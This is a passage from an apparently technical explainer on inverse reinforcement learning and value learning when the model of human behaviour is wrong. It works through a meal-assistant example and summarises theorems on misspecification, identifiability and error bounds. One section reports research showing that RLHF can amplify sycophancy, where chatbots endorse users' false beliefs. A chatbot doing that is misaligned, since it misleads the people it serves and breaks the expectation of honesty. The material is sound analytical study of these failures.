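The designer might suspect that two values are too few and allow v to be any real number. The best fit is then the v for which 1/(1 + e^−v) = 0.4, which is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The assistant now believes that the user has a mild preference for snacks instead of a strong one, but the sign is still wrong. The larger set of values also makes the error harder to notice. An assistant limited to two values ends up predicting healthy meals 27% of the time when the user picks them 40% of the time, and someone could notice that difference. With every value allowed, the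 KL divergence of the best fit is zero, so the assistant is no longer misspecified and its predictions are perfect.

The assistant also grows more certain of the wrong number. When the model is smooth enough and has a single best fit, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around that fit, with a width that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved this for misspecified models in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, shows that the smoothness conditions are unnecessary if the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave, as they are for the assistant's formula with a uniform prior on v. The standard deviation of the assistant's posterior is about 0.20 after 100 choices and 0.065 after 1,000. After 1,000 choices, its 95% interval runs from about −0.53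 to −0.28, far from the true value of +1.

When a model is misspecified, such an interval may not even reliably contain the best fit. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner that estimates an average and assumes that its measurements have a variance of 1. If the true variance is 9, the learner's intervals are three times too narrow, and its 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If the true variance is below 1, the intervals are too wide.

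A wrong behaviour model does not always lead to wrong values. If the user picked healthy meals 60% of the time, the hypothesis v = +1 would still be wrong about the rate, with a KL divergence of 0.040. But v = −1 would be further off, so the assistant would converge to the true value, v = +1. In this example, the assistant converges to the wrong value only if temptation pushes the rate below 50%.

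### When two hypotheses fit equally well

If the user picks healthy meals exactly half the time, both hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.120, and the theorem does not determine which of them the assistant will believe. Its log-odds go up or down by 1 with equal probability at each meal, so they follow a random walk with no drift. Such a walk eventually passes every level in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often. The assistant therefore keeps switching between near certainty that the user prefers healthy meals and near certainty of the opposite. Berk's paper already included an example in which the posterior fails to converge.

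Although the data favour neither value, the assistant is usually very confident in one of them. After 100 choices, there is a 62% chance that it is more than 99.7% sure of one value or the other. After 10,000 choices, the chance is 96%.

An exact tie would be a coincidence, but a near tie is hard to distinguish from one for a long time. If the user picks healthy meals 49% of the time, the log-odds fall by only 0.02 per choice on average, while random swings grow with the square root of the number of choices. The total drift takes about 2,500 choices to match a typical swing, which is more than two years at three meals a day.

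The designer could stop the oscillation by adding the hypothesis v = 0, under which the user has no preference and picks each meal half the time. The assistant would then converge to v = 0, a stable but false belief.

### How behaviour models go wrong

Mishandling temptation is only one way a behaviour model can fail. Steinhardt and Evans list several others, and each can make a false hypothesis about a person's values fit their behaviour best.

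*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates a character who walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. The character prefers a vegetarian café but discounts hyperbolically, so a doughnut shop becomes hard to resist up close. On three outings, the character ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A learner whose model leaves out this bias concludes that the character prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. A learner whose model includes the bias correctly infers that the character is more likely to prefer the café, though only with a probability of 0.59.

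Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people similar walks. The participants favoured explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it. However, they had first seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café, and a learner may not have such evidence.

A wrong model can also lead the learner to discount the evidence that should correct it. When the procrastinating Alice finally does her task, the learner that models her as rational apart from random noise infers that her choices are very noisy, rather than that she cared about the task all along. Its estimate of how much she cares then returns to roughly where it started.

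Steinhardt and Evans consider addiction a deeper problem. Their example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations, including hypothetical ones. People doubt the theory because of what they know about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that such knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

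**Missing information.** If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that this person wanted a walk. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, and the learner infers that resetting passwords is the goal.

**Wrong action sets.** If a learner thinks a person could have done something that was in fact impossible, it may infer that the person wanted to avoid it. Suppose the meal assistant's user has no problem with temptation and picks the healthy meal 73.1% of the time when it is available. But the canteen sells out of healthy meals on half the days, and the assistant doesn't know. It sees the user pick the healthy meal only 37% of the time and converges to the belief that the user prefers snacks. The assistant makes this mistake whenever the healthy meal is missing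 on more than about 32% of days.

A person can also fail to notice an available option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without seeing the plain packet beside it, which is cheaper and holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

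Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that learned from a person's route through a grid with patches of lava. When they drew the options at random, a wrong assumption about which routes the person could choose from usually made no difference to how well the robot then acted. But the damage was sometimes large, especially when the person lacked the best option and the real and assumed sets of options each contained routes that the other did not. In the worst case, the person's choice has the lowest true reward of all the options the robot assumes were available, and the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

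Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions about the mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the learner cannot observe, so the answer is built into the software that labels the actions.

**Long-term plans.** Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that believes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. According to Steinhardt and Evans, a learner that knows about the goal can easily make worse predictions if it gets some details wrong.

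Suppose the first learner gives boring work a probability of 99% every day. Its log-likelihood over the 100 days is −5.6, most of it from the last day. Suppose the second learner is slightly unsure how the person will pursue the goal and gives each day's actual action a probability of 94%. Its log-likelihood is −6.2. By Berk's theorem, a learner that weighed these two hypotheses on data from many such people would become certain that they enjoy boredom. It would then expect them to carry on with the boring task even if a short cut to the goal appeared.

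Incomplete records can make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an online service may log someone reading course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or the internship that followed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that an agent can perform very badly if its learner makes a related mistake, treating data about a state's long-run value as evidence of its immediate reward. In the paper's example, the first of three states gives no reward, the second gives −1 per step, and the third gives a positive reward but can be reached only through the second. The learner infers a reward equal to long-run value plus a constant. Suppose the third state's reward is 10 and each attempt to move from the first state to the second works half the time. The best policy then earns an average of 2.25 per step. But the learned reward is 4.5 higher for the second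 state than for the first, because the second leads to the third. An agent that maximises this learned reward stays in the second state forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

**People who are still learning.** A person's way of choosing may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error mostly treats the person's policy as fixed, even though people often have to find out what they like. A user who has never tried lentils may avoid them for a month and then eat them every week. An assistant that multiplies the likelihoods of all these choices as if they came from one fixed policy will infer a compromise that describes neither period.

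### A circle of preferences

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for learning from comparisons, uses the same formula as the meal assistant. It gives every option a score and assumes that a person prefers one option to another with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first option's score minus the second's. AI developers fit the model to people's judgements of chatbot responses and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

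*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) constructs a case that this model cannot represent. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false beliefs. In this case, there are four possible responses to a user's mistake. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

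Shapira and colleagues then compare the agreeing responses with the correcting ones, weighting each by how often the chatbot produces it. In people's actual preferences, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the fitted scores would also favour agreement by an average of 0.316. Instead, they favour correction by 0.066. To fit the circular preferences, the model has to shrink the strongest one, so it predicts that people prefer b to d only 58% of the time.

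The calculation assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not change the result. The fitting procedure also minimises KL divergence, so a Bayesian learner with the same model would end up with the same scores.

The reversal depends on how one averages. The near-unanimous preference for b over d contributes a lot to the average log-odds but much less to a simple win rate. Agreeing responses win only about 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, which fits the order of the learned scores. When preferences form a circle, there may be no single correct ranking for a model to recover. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the learned scores must favour agreement if the average log-odds favour it by a large enough margin relative to the model's average error in predicting the comparisons.

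## Judge how much error in the behaviour model can be tolerated

No behaviour model of a real person is exactly right, so anyone judging a value learner has to ask which errors would change its conclusion. In the last section, the assistant still learned the right value when temptation lowered the rate of healthy meals from 73.1% to 60%, but it learned the reverse when temptation lowered the rate to 40%. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors can be tolerated for the standard behaviour models.

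### Errors that leave the right plan in place

They first define when an inferred reward function counts as right. The same behaviour can be optimal under different reward functions, so they group reward functions in two ways. In the coarser grouping, two reward functions belong together if they have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In the finer grouping, the two must also rank all other policies in the same order.

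With unlimited data, the learner then finds a reward function for which its behaviour model predicts the person's behaviour. The model is robust to an error if this reward function is always in the same group as the true one, whatever the true one is. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that would lead the learner to the right group without the error is robust to it if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function in the same group as the true one.

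A wrong temperature passes the test. The meal assistant's formula is the simplest case of the Boltzmann model. Its temperature setting describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the assistant sets it to 1 but the true setting is 3. A user with v = 1 picks healthy meals 95.3% of the time, which the assistant's model predicts for v = 3. Tripling a reward function does not change how it ranks policies, so the error is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates any wrong temperature, but tolerates no other error if the whole ranking has to be right.

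*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling for a related noisy model. It also allows the person to be slightly mistaken about the goal, as long as a reward function near the true one explains their behaviour. The learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data.

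Rescaling is harmless only if it applies to everything the learner compares. If the assistant already knows what money is worth to the user, a wrong temperature rescales only its estimate of what food is worth. The assistant can then buy the wrong food when prices differ, as in the earlier example where healthy food costs more.

The Boltzmann model tolerates many more errors if only the optimal policies have to be right. The person must still take every action with some positive probability and take the best actions most often in every situation. Suppose a user values salad most, then soup, then crisps, but picks salad 50% of the time, crisps 30% and soup 20%. An assistant using this model will correctly infer that salad is best, but it will also infer that the user prefers crisps to soup, so it will buy crisps when salad runs out.

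The tempted user who picks healthy meals 40% of the time falls outside even this larger set, because they are more likely to pick the worse meal. The assistant therefore infers a negative v, as before. Changing the temperature cannot fix this, because the Boltzmann model predicts a rate above 50% for every positive v at every positive temperature. If the user picked healthy meals 60% of the time, the assistant would infer a v of 0.405, which has the right sign.

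The model of perfect choice tolerates no error. It predicts that the person takes only optimal actions, so its prediction is the same for every reward function with the same optimal policies. The person's behaviour can therefore match a reward function with the right optimal policies only if it is exactly what the model predicts for the true reward function. A user who picks healthy meals 73.1% of the time also sometimes picks snacks, which fits the model only if both are equally good. Even without error, optimal behaviour does not reveal how a person ranks the worse policies.

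The third standard model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. If the whole ranking has to be right, the only error this model tolerates is a wrong weight on the bonus.

### Errors about time and about the world

A learner that observes plans instead of single choices also has to assume a discount factor (the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay) and the dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome). Skalse and Abate prove that very broad classes of behaviour models, including all three standard ones, tolerate no error in either.

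Suppose the user can have a snack today, worth 0, or cook today and eat the meal tomorrow. The user's discount factor is 0.95 per day, but the assistant assumes 0.90. From the user's choices, it correctly infers that the cooking plan is worth 1. This could mean a reward of 1 for cooking and 0 for the meal, or 91 for cooking and −100 for the meal, because 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1. The behaviour model predicts the same choices for both pairs of rewards. But at the user's real discount factor, the second pair makes the plan worth 91 − 95 = −4, which is worse than the snack.

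A smaller error does not remove the problem if rewards can be arbitrarily large. If the assistant assumed 0.949, offsetting rewards of about 100 would change the plan's worth by only 0.1, but offsetting rewards of about 10,000 would change it by 10. A small error is much less dangerous if the designer can rule out enormous rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true reward function.

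The example for the dynamics is a character on a grid. On slippery ground, a step to the right is equally likely to take the character straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so stepping right on slippery ground is equally worthwhile under either. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it. A learner that is wrong about the ground can therefore infer the opposite of what the character wants.

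For a Boltzmann learner, these errors cancel out as long as it plans in the same setting with the same wrong assumption. An assistant that uses 0.90 throughout values the cooking plan at 1, just as the user does, and recommends it. The errors cause damage when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the inferred rewards in a new setting. The purpose of the learning therefore matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs to know a person's true intentions if it is meant to find out what they want, but not if it only has to imitate them.

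### How far off the inferred rewards are

Grouping reward functions does not distinguish small errors from disastrous ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each function that do not affect how it ranks policies, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs. If a learner acts on the wrong reward function, the most a person can lose, as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance.

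With just two meals, scaling preserves only the sign of v. The assistant therefore ends up at distance 1 from the truth if a user who values healthy meals picks them 49% of the time, and at distance 0 if the user picks them 51% of the time.

Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity is general. If small changes in rewards produce only small changes in predicted behaviour, as in both noisy models, then no limit on the size of the model's prediction errors can guarantee a distance below 1. In the simplest case, a near tie, the assistant predicts that a user with v = 0.01 will choose healthy meals 50.25% of the time. If the user actually chooses them 49.75% of the time, the assistant infers v = −0.01 and gets the ranking backwards.

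Such a user hardly cares which meal arrives, and Skalse and Abate agree that this case alone is not too concerning. They show, however, that requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help. A reward function that gives 10 units for eating anything and an extra 0.01 for eating something healthy is large, but the choice between meals is still almost a tie. The user would still lose only 0.01 per meal. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is, because it measures loss as a share of the most the user could lose.

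The results on the discount factor and the dynamics are more worrying, because offsetting rewards can make the actual loss large. However small the error in either, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in a behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

### When a better model gives better values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its learner describes the reward function by parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the data most probable. The paper measures the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the behaviour model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real choices.

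Their first result is negative. For any data set of continuous actions, such as how hard someone pushes a lever, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. They give this person a tiny spike of extra probability at exactly the actions in the data. If the spikes are narrow enough, they hardly affect the KL divergence, but they greatly change which θ best explains the data. For example, suppose the only observed action is at the top of the scale, so the learner infers a θ near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and the person greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around the observed one.

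Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data set exactly. It is also a weakness of that data set, since new choices by the same person would rarely fall on such narrow spikes.

Their positive result assumes that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the log-probability of every choice, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. They then state that

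expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL

The KL divergence here compares the model with the person's real choices at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person gets into. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The learner picks the θ with the highest average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, any θ at a distance d from this peak has an average log-likelihood at least cd²/2 lower.
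2. If the learner's error is d, the true θ is therefore at least cd²/2 below the peak.
3. No hypothesis predicts better on average than the true distribution, and the model at the true θ falls short of the true distribution by exactly the KL divergence. So the true θ is at most that far below the peak.

Together, these give the bound, cd²/2 ≤ KL. The argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, not for the person's real behaviour. Hong and colleagues also state the bound for limited data, but their proof wrongly treats one average as a KL divergence. The data come from a different distribution, so that average can be negative. Step 3 can also fail with limited data because the learner can fit noise. The bound is therefore most reliable for large data sets.

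In the meal example, c is about 0.045 if v lies between −3 and 3. Suppose mild temptation lowers the rate of healthy meals from 73.1% to 70%. The KL divergence is then 0.0024, so the inferred v must be within 0.33 of the true value of 1. The inferred value is actually 0.85. At a rate of 40%, the KL divergence is 0.240 and the bound allows an error of up to 3.3, which is too large to guarantee the right sign. The bound guarantees the right sign only when the rate is above about 63%, although the assistant gets the sign right at rates down to 50%.

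### How plausible log-concavity is

For repeated choices between two meals, the condition holds as long as v has limits. It is harder to meet for plans. According to Hong and colleagues, log-concavity requires that an action that has become less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. In their counterexample, going up from the middle of a 3 × 3 grid is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and is the best move only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. If someone keeps going up, θ may be very low or very high, so the likelihood has two peaks. A small error in the behaviour model can then move the learner from one peak to the other.

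Any action that serves several purposes can have this shape. A user might go to the supermarket if they strongly want vegetables or strongly want crisps, and stay at home if they don't care much about either. The trip is therefore evidence that v is far from zero, but not of its sign. Such actions are common, so a proof that relies on log-concavity should establish it for the choices the learner will see.

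The condition as stated also fails whenever a choice gives no information about θ, because the log-probability is then flat in θ. This is less serious, since the argument above needs only the average log-likelihood to be curved, and enough informative choices can make up for some uninformative ones.

### Why the conclusions differ

The theorems are compatible because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, so inferring −0.01 instead of 0.01 is a tiny error. Skalse and Abate compare how rewards rank policies, so the same mistake is the largest possible error because it reverses the ranking. They object that parameters can be close even if they rank policies in opposite ways, and far apart even if the rankings are identical. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because a learned reward function may be used in an unknown environment, and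 in some environments even small differences in rewards lead to large losses.

They also assume that a single θ fits the data best. This excludes cases like the cooking plan, where moderate and extreme rewards fit the data equally well under the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate include those cases, and a model fails their test if it has even one bad pair of reward functions. The assumption of a unique best fit is often false, so the hopeful result applies only after someone has shown that the data can distinguish between the candidate values.

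The two groups seem to differ most on the discount factor. Hong and colleagues prove that a wrong discount factor produces a KL divergence at most proportional to the error, but the constant is very large. For a grid with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 1.6. The divergence therefore vanishes as the error goes to zero, but the bound is too loose to be useful for an error of realistic size.

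*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a learner that learns from people's stated preferences with an inexact model of its environment. With suitable settings, the bias shrinks with the square root of the average error in the learner's beliefs about the state of the environment. Cutting that error to a hundredth therefore cuts the bias to about a tenth.

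### Early experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three small grids. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer reward of 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. The learner assumed noisy but unbiased planning and had to infer what the goal was worth. Its error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

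They then collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human. They gave the learner behaviour models that ranged from near-optimal play to this program, and its estimate of the pad's location improved as its model came closer to the program. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the learner inferred only one number in each experiment, which leaves few ways to go wrong. In the human test, every improved model was also a mixture that already included the program treated as the true human.

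*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) covers a wider range of biases. Its simulated people were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses, convinced that they controlled chance events, or biased in other ways, and they acted in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that treated these people as noisily rational could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without considering a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that the larger one cannot be worth much more.

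Approximate models often worked much better. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and a learner that modelled the person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula did too.

Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information. It gained 0.696 from a driver who planned only three steps ahead. In these simulations, the learner's wrong model was therefore a larger problem than the bias.

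Judging an error by its average effect can miss rare disasters. In the lava-grid simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a robot's wrong assumption about which routes were available to a person usually caused no loss compared with knowing the real options. The most harmful kind of mistake occurred when the person lacked the best route, and the real and assumed options each included routes missing from the other. Over 24 trials of this kind, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the person lacked the best route but the robot's assumed options included all of the real ones, the mean loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

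Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, but their evidence is modest. When the person's real options and the assumed options both included the best route, assuming extra options improved the result by an average of only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. They also prove that mistakes about the options cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. Real biases may not be balanced in this way. When a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere, the loss was 0.67.

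### Wrong assumptions about how people learn

The errors discussed so far concern people who already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. A simulated person faces four slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests a machine, and a robot decides which one to play. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

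If the robot treats the person as someone who already knows the best machine, it can play whichever machine the person has suggested most often. This strategy can provably fail forever. A person who always picks the machine with the best results so far may try a good machine, have bad luck and switch to a worse one. Once the robot and the person settle on the same machine, neither gets any new evidence about the others.

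They trained six robots, each on the assumption that the person follows a different rule for choosing machines, and tested each robot with people who followed each of the six rules. Five of the rules describe ways of learning. The mostly greedy learner usually picks the machine with the best results so far and occasionally picks at random. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats a machine after a payout and switches after a loss. Thompson sampling picks each machine with the probability that it is the best. The upper-credible-limit rule favours machines that might turn out to be good, and the Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy for someone playing alone. The sixth rule describes a person who already knows the best machine but sometimes makes mistakes.

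The table gives the average change in total payout due to the robot's help.

| How the person really learns | Robot assumes the right rule | Best result with a wrong learning rule | Worst result with a wrong learning rule | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −0.11 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.66 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
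| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +2.51 | −1.19 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −0.28 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew the best machine did worse than no robot for four of the five kinds of learner. Assuming the wrong learning rule was also harmful in 11 of 20 combinations. Even the right assumption slightly harmed people who used the Gittins index, because they already played almost perfectly and the robot's training was only approximate.

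The harm also depended on the direction of the mistake. The robot trained for mostly greedy learners helped people who used win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit, but every robot trained for a different rule left mostly greedy learners worse off.

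## Check whether the evidence can tell values and biases apart

If a wrong behaviour model leads a value learner to the wrong values, having it learn the person's biases too can restore joint realizability. But several combinations of values and biases may fit the evidence equally well.

Take the user who values healthy meals but picks them only 40% of the time. Suppose the designer gives each hypothesis a second number, b, for the pull of temptation. It is negative if temptation pushes the user towards snacks. The user now picks the healthy meal with probability 1/(1 + e^−(v + b)). Consider two hypotheses:

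- The temptation hypothesis: the user values healthy meals (v = +1), with a pull of −1.405 towards snacks.
- The taste hypothesis: the user mildly prefers snacks (v = −0.405), with no pull.

Under both hypotheses, v + b is −0.405, so both predict healthy meals 40% of the time. Every choice therefore multiplies their odds by 1, and the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. The true hypothesis is in the prior and the assistant assigns the correct probability to each choice, but it never learns what the user values.

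The prior therefore also determines what the assistant does. An assistant that maximises expected value stocks healthy food whenever the average v is positive, that is, when the temptation hypothesis has a probability above 0.405/1.405, or about 29%. At 50%, it stocks healthy food even for a user who really prefers snacks.

Allowing more values and pulls does not help. Suppose v and b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited data determine their sum, but the standard deviation of v only falls from 1 to 0.71. The assistant's probability that the user values healthy meals converges to 39%.

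### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this with the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

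The theorem assumes that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann combine it with an earlier result about agents that don't know their reward function. Whatever such an agent does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible agent could. Behaviour alone cannot rule out that reward function, because it rules out none. A prior could make this worst case very improbable, but the learner would then be relying on the prior rather than on the person's behaviour.

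### Why simplicity does not settle it

Learners usually escape results like this by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then give three absurd explanations that are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

1. The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
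2. The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person gets −1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations needs only a few more lines of code than the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy's shortest program, because running the planner on the reward function outputs the policy. So in any reasonable programming language, all three are within a small constant of the length of the simplest explanation. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

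Reversing the signs of the true explanation causes a similar problem. A user who picks healthy meals 73.1% of the time may value them and usually pick the better option, or may value snacks and usually pick the worse one. The two explanations have similar lengths, so a simplicity prior gives them similar probabilities, and the data never change the ratio. Their lengths can still differ by a few bits. If one explanation is ten bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit puts the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. But the theorem doesn't establish which explanation is longer.

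Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

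This part of the argument is weaker. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Critics also argue that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since one can always propose a "law" that lists every event. If the reasonable explanation is the simplest, the absurd ones lose some of their advantage. The sign-reversed explanation remains a close competitor either way.

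### Which ambiguities matter for action

Even a learner with the right behaviour model usually cannot identify a single reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat this ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision.

**Rescaling.** A learner can never infer the scale of the rewards from perfectly rational behaviour, and it can infer the scale from noisy behaviour only if it knows how noisy the person is. As in the last section, not knowing the scale is harmless unless the learner compares the inferred rewards with something whose worth it already knows.

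**Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and the potential Φ(s) can be any number for each state. After discounting, the amount added for reaching a state is cancelled by the amount subtracted on the next step. The values of all plans from the same starting point therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In the cooking example from the last section, giving the state of having cooked a potential of 100 turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 91 and −100 when γ is 0.90.

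If an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour depends only on their average reward. **Redistribution** raises the reward for one outcome and lowers it for another while leaving the average unchanged, as on the slippery ground in the last section.

For the two standard noisy models with known settings, Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities in the reward function. Skalse and Abate conclude that these are harmless if the learner acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, because every reward function that fits the data then ranks all policies in the same order. If either changes at all, the reward functions that fit can include pairs that rank policies in opposite orders. For changes in the environment, this result relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

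*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability fits any behaviour perfectly. For the meal assistant's user, this gives −0.916 for a healthy meal and −0.511 for a snack, a difference of −0.405, which is the taste hypothesis again. The ambiguity is harmful for the person doing a boring task to reach a distant goal, because this method rewards the task itself, so an assistant would again expect them to ignore a short cut.

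An assistant may know a user's bias exactly and still be unable to correct for it. Suppose the user multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5, and the assistant knows this but wants to plan as a more patient user would, multiplying them by 0.95. Offsetting rewards can then mislead the assistant as they did with the cooking plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves more generally that, unless the user and the patient planner apply the same factor to the first step of delay, for every reward function there is another that predicts the same behaviour but gives the patient planner different optimal policies.

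### Evidence from several contexts

Observing a person in different circumstances can remove much of this ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can rearrange a maze and watch an optimal agent solve each version. If the experimenter can choose any mazes, a small number of them is enough to determine the reward function up to harmless changes such as rescaling. For one of the noisy models, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies exactly which pairs of environments differ enough.

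All these results assume the learner knows how the person plans. If it doesn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies no matter how many environments the learner sees.

The meal assistant needs a context in which it knows the bias. Suppose the user also orders some meals a week ahead, and that these orders are free of temptation. The temptation hypothesis then predicts healthy orders at a rate of 0.731, and the taste hypothesis predicts 0.400. If the temptation hypothesis is true, each order moves the log-odds towards it by an average of

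0.731 ln(0.731/0.400) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.600) = 0.225

This is 0.225 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Starting from even odds, twenty orders bring the expected log-odds to 4.5, which corresponds to odds of about 90 to 1. If the taste hypothesis is true, each order moves the log-odds the other way by 0.240 on average.

The calculation depends on the claim that advance orders are free of any pull. Suppose instead that the user mildly prefers snacks but likes to look virtuous when ordering ahead:

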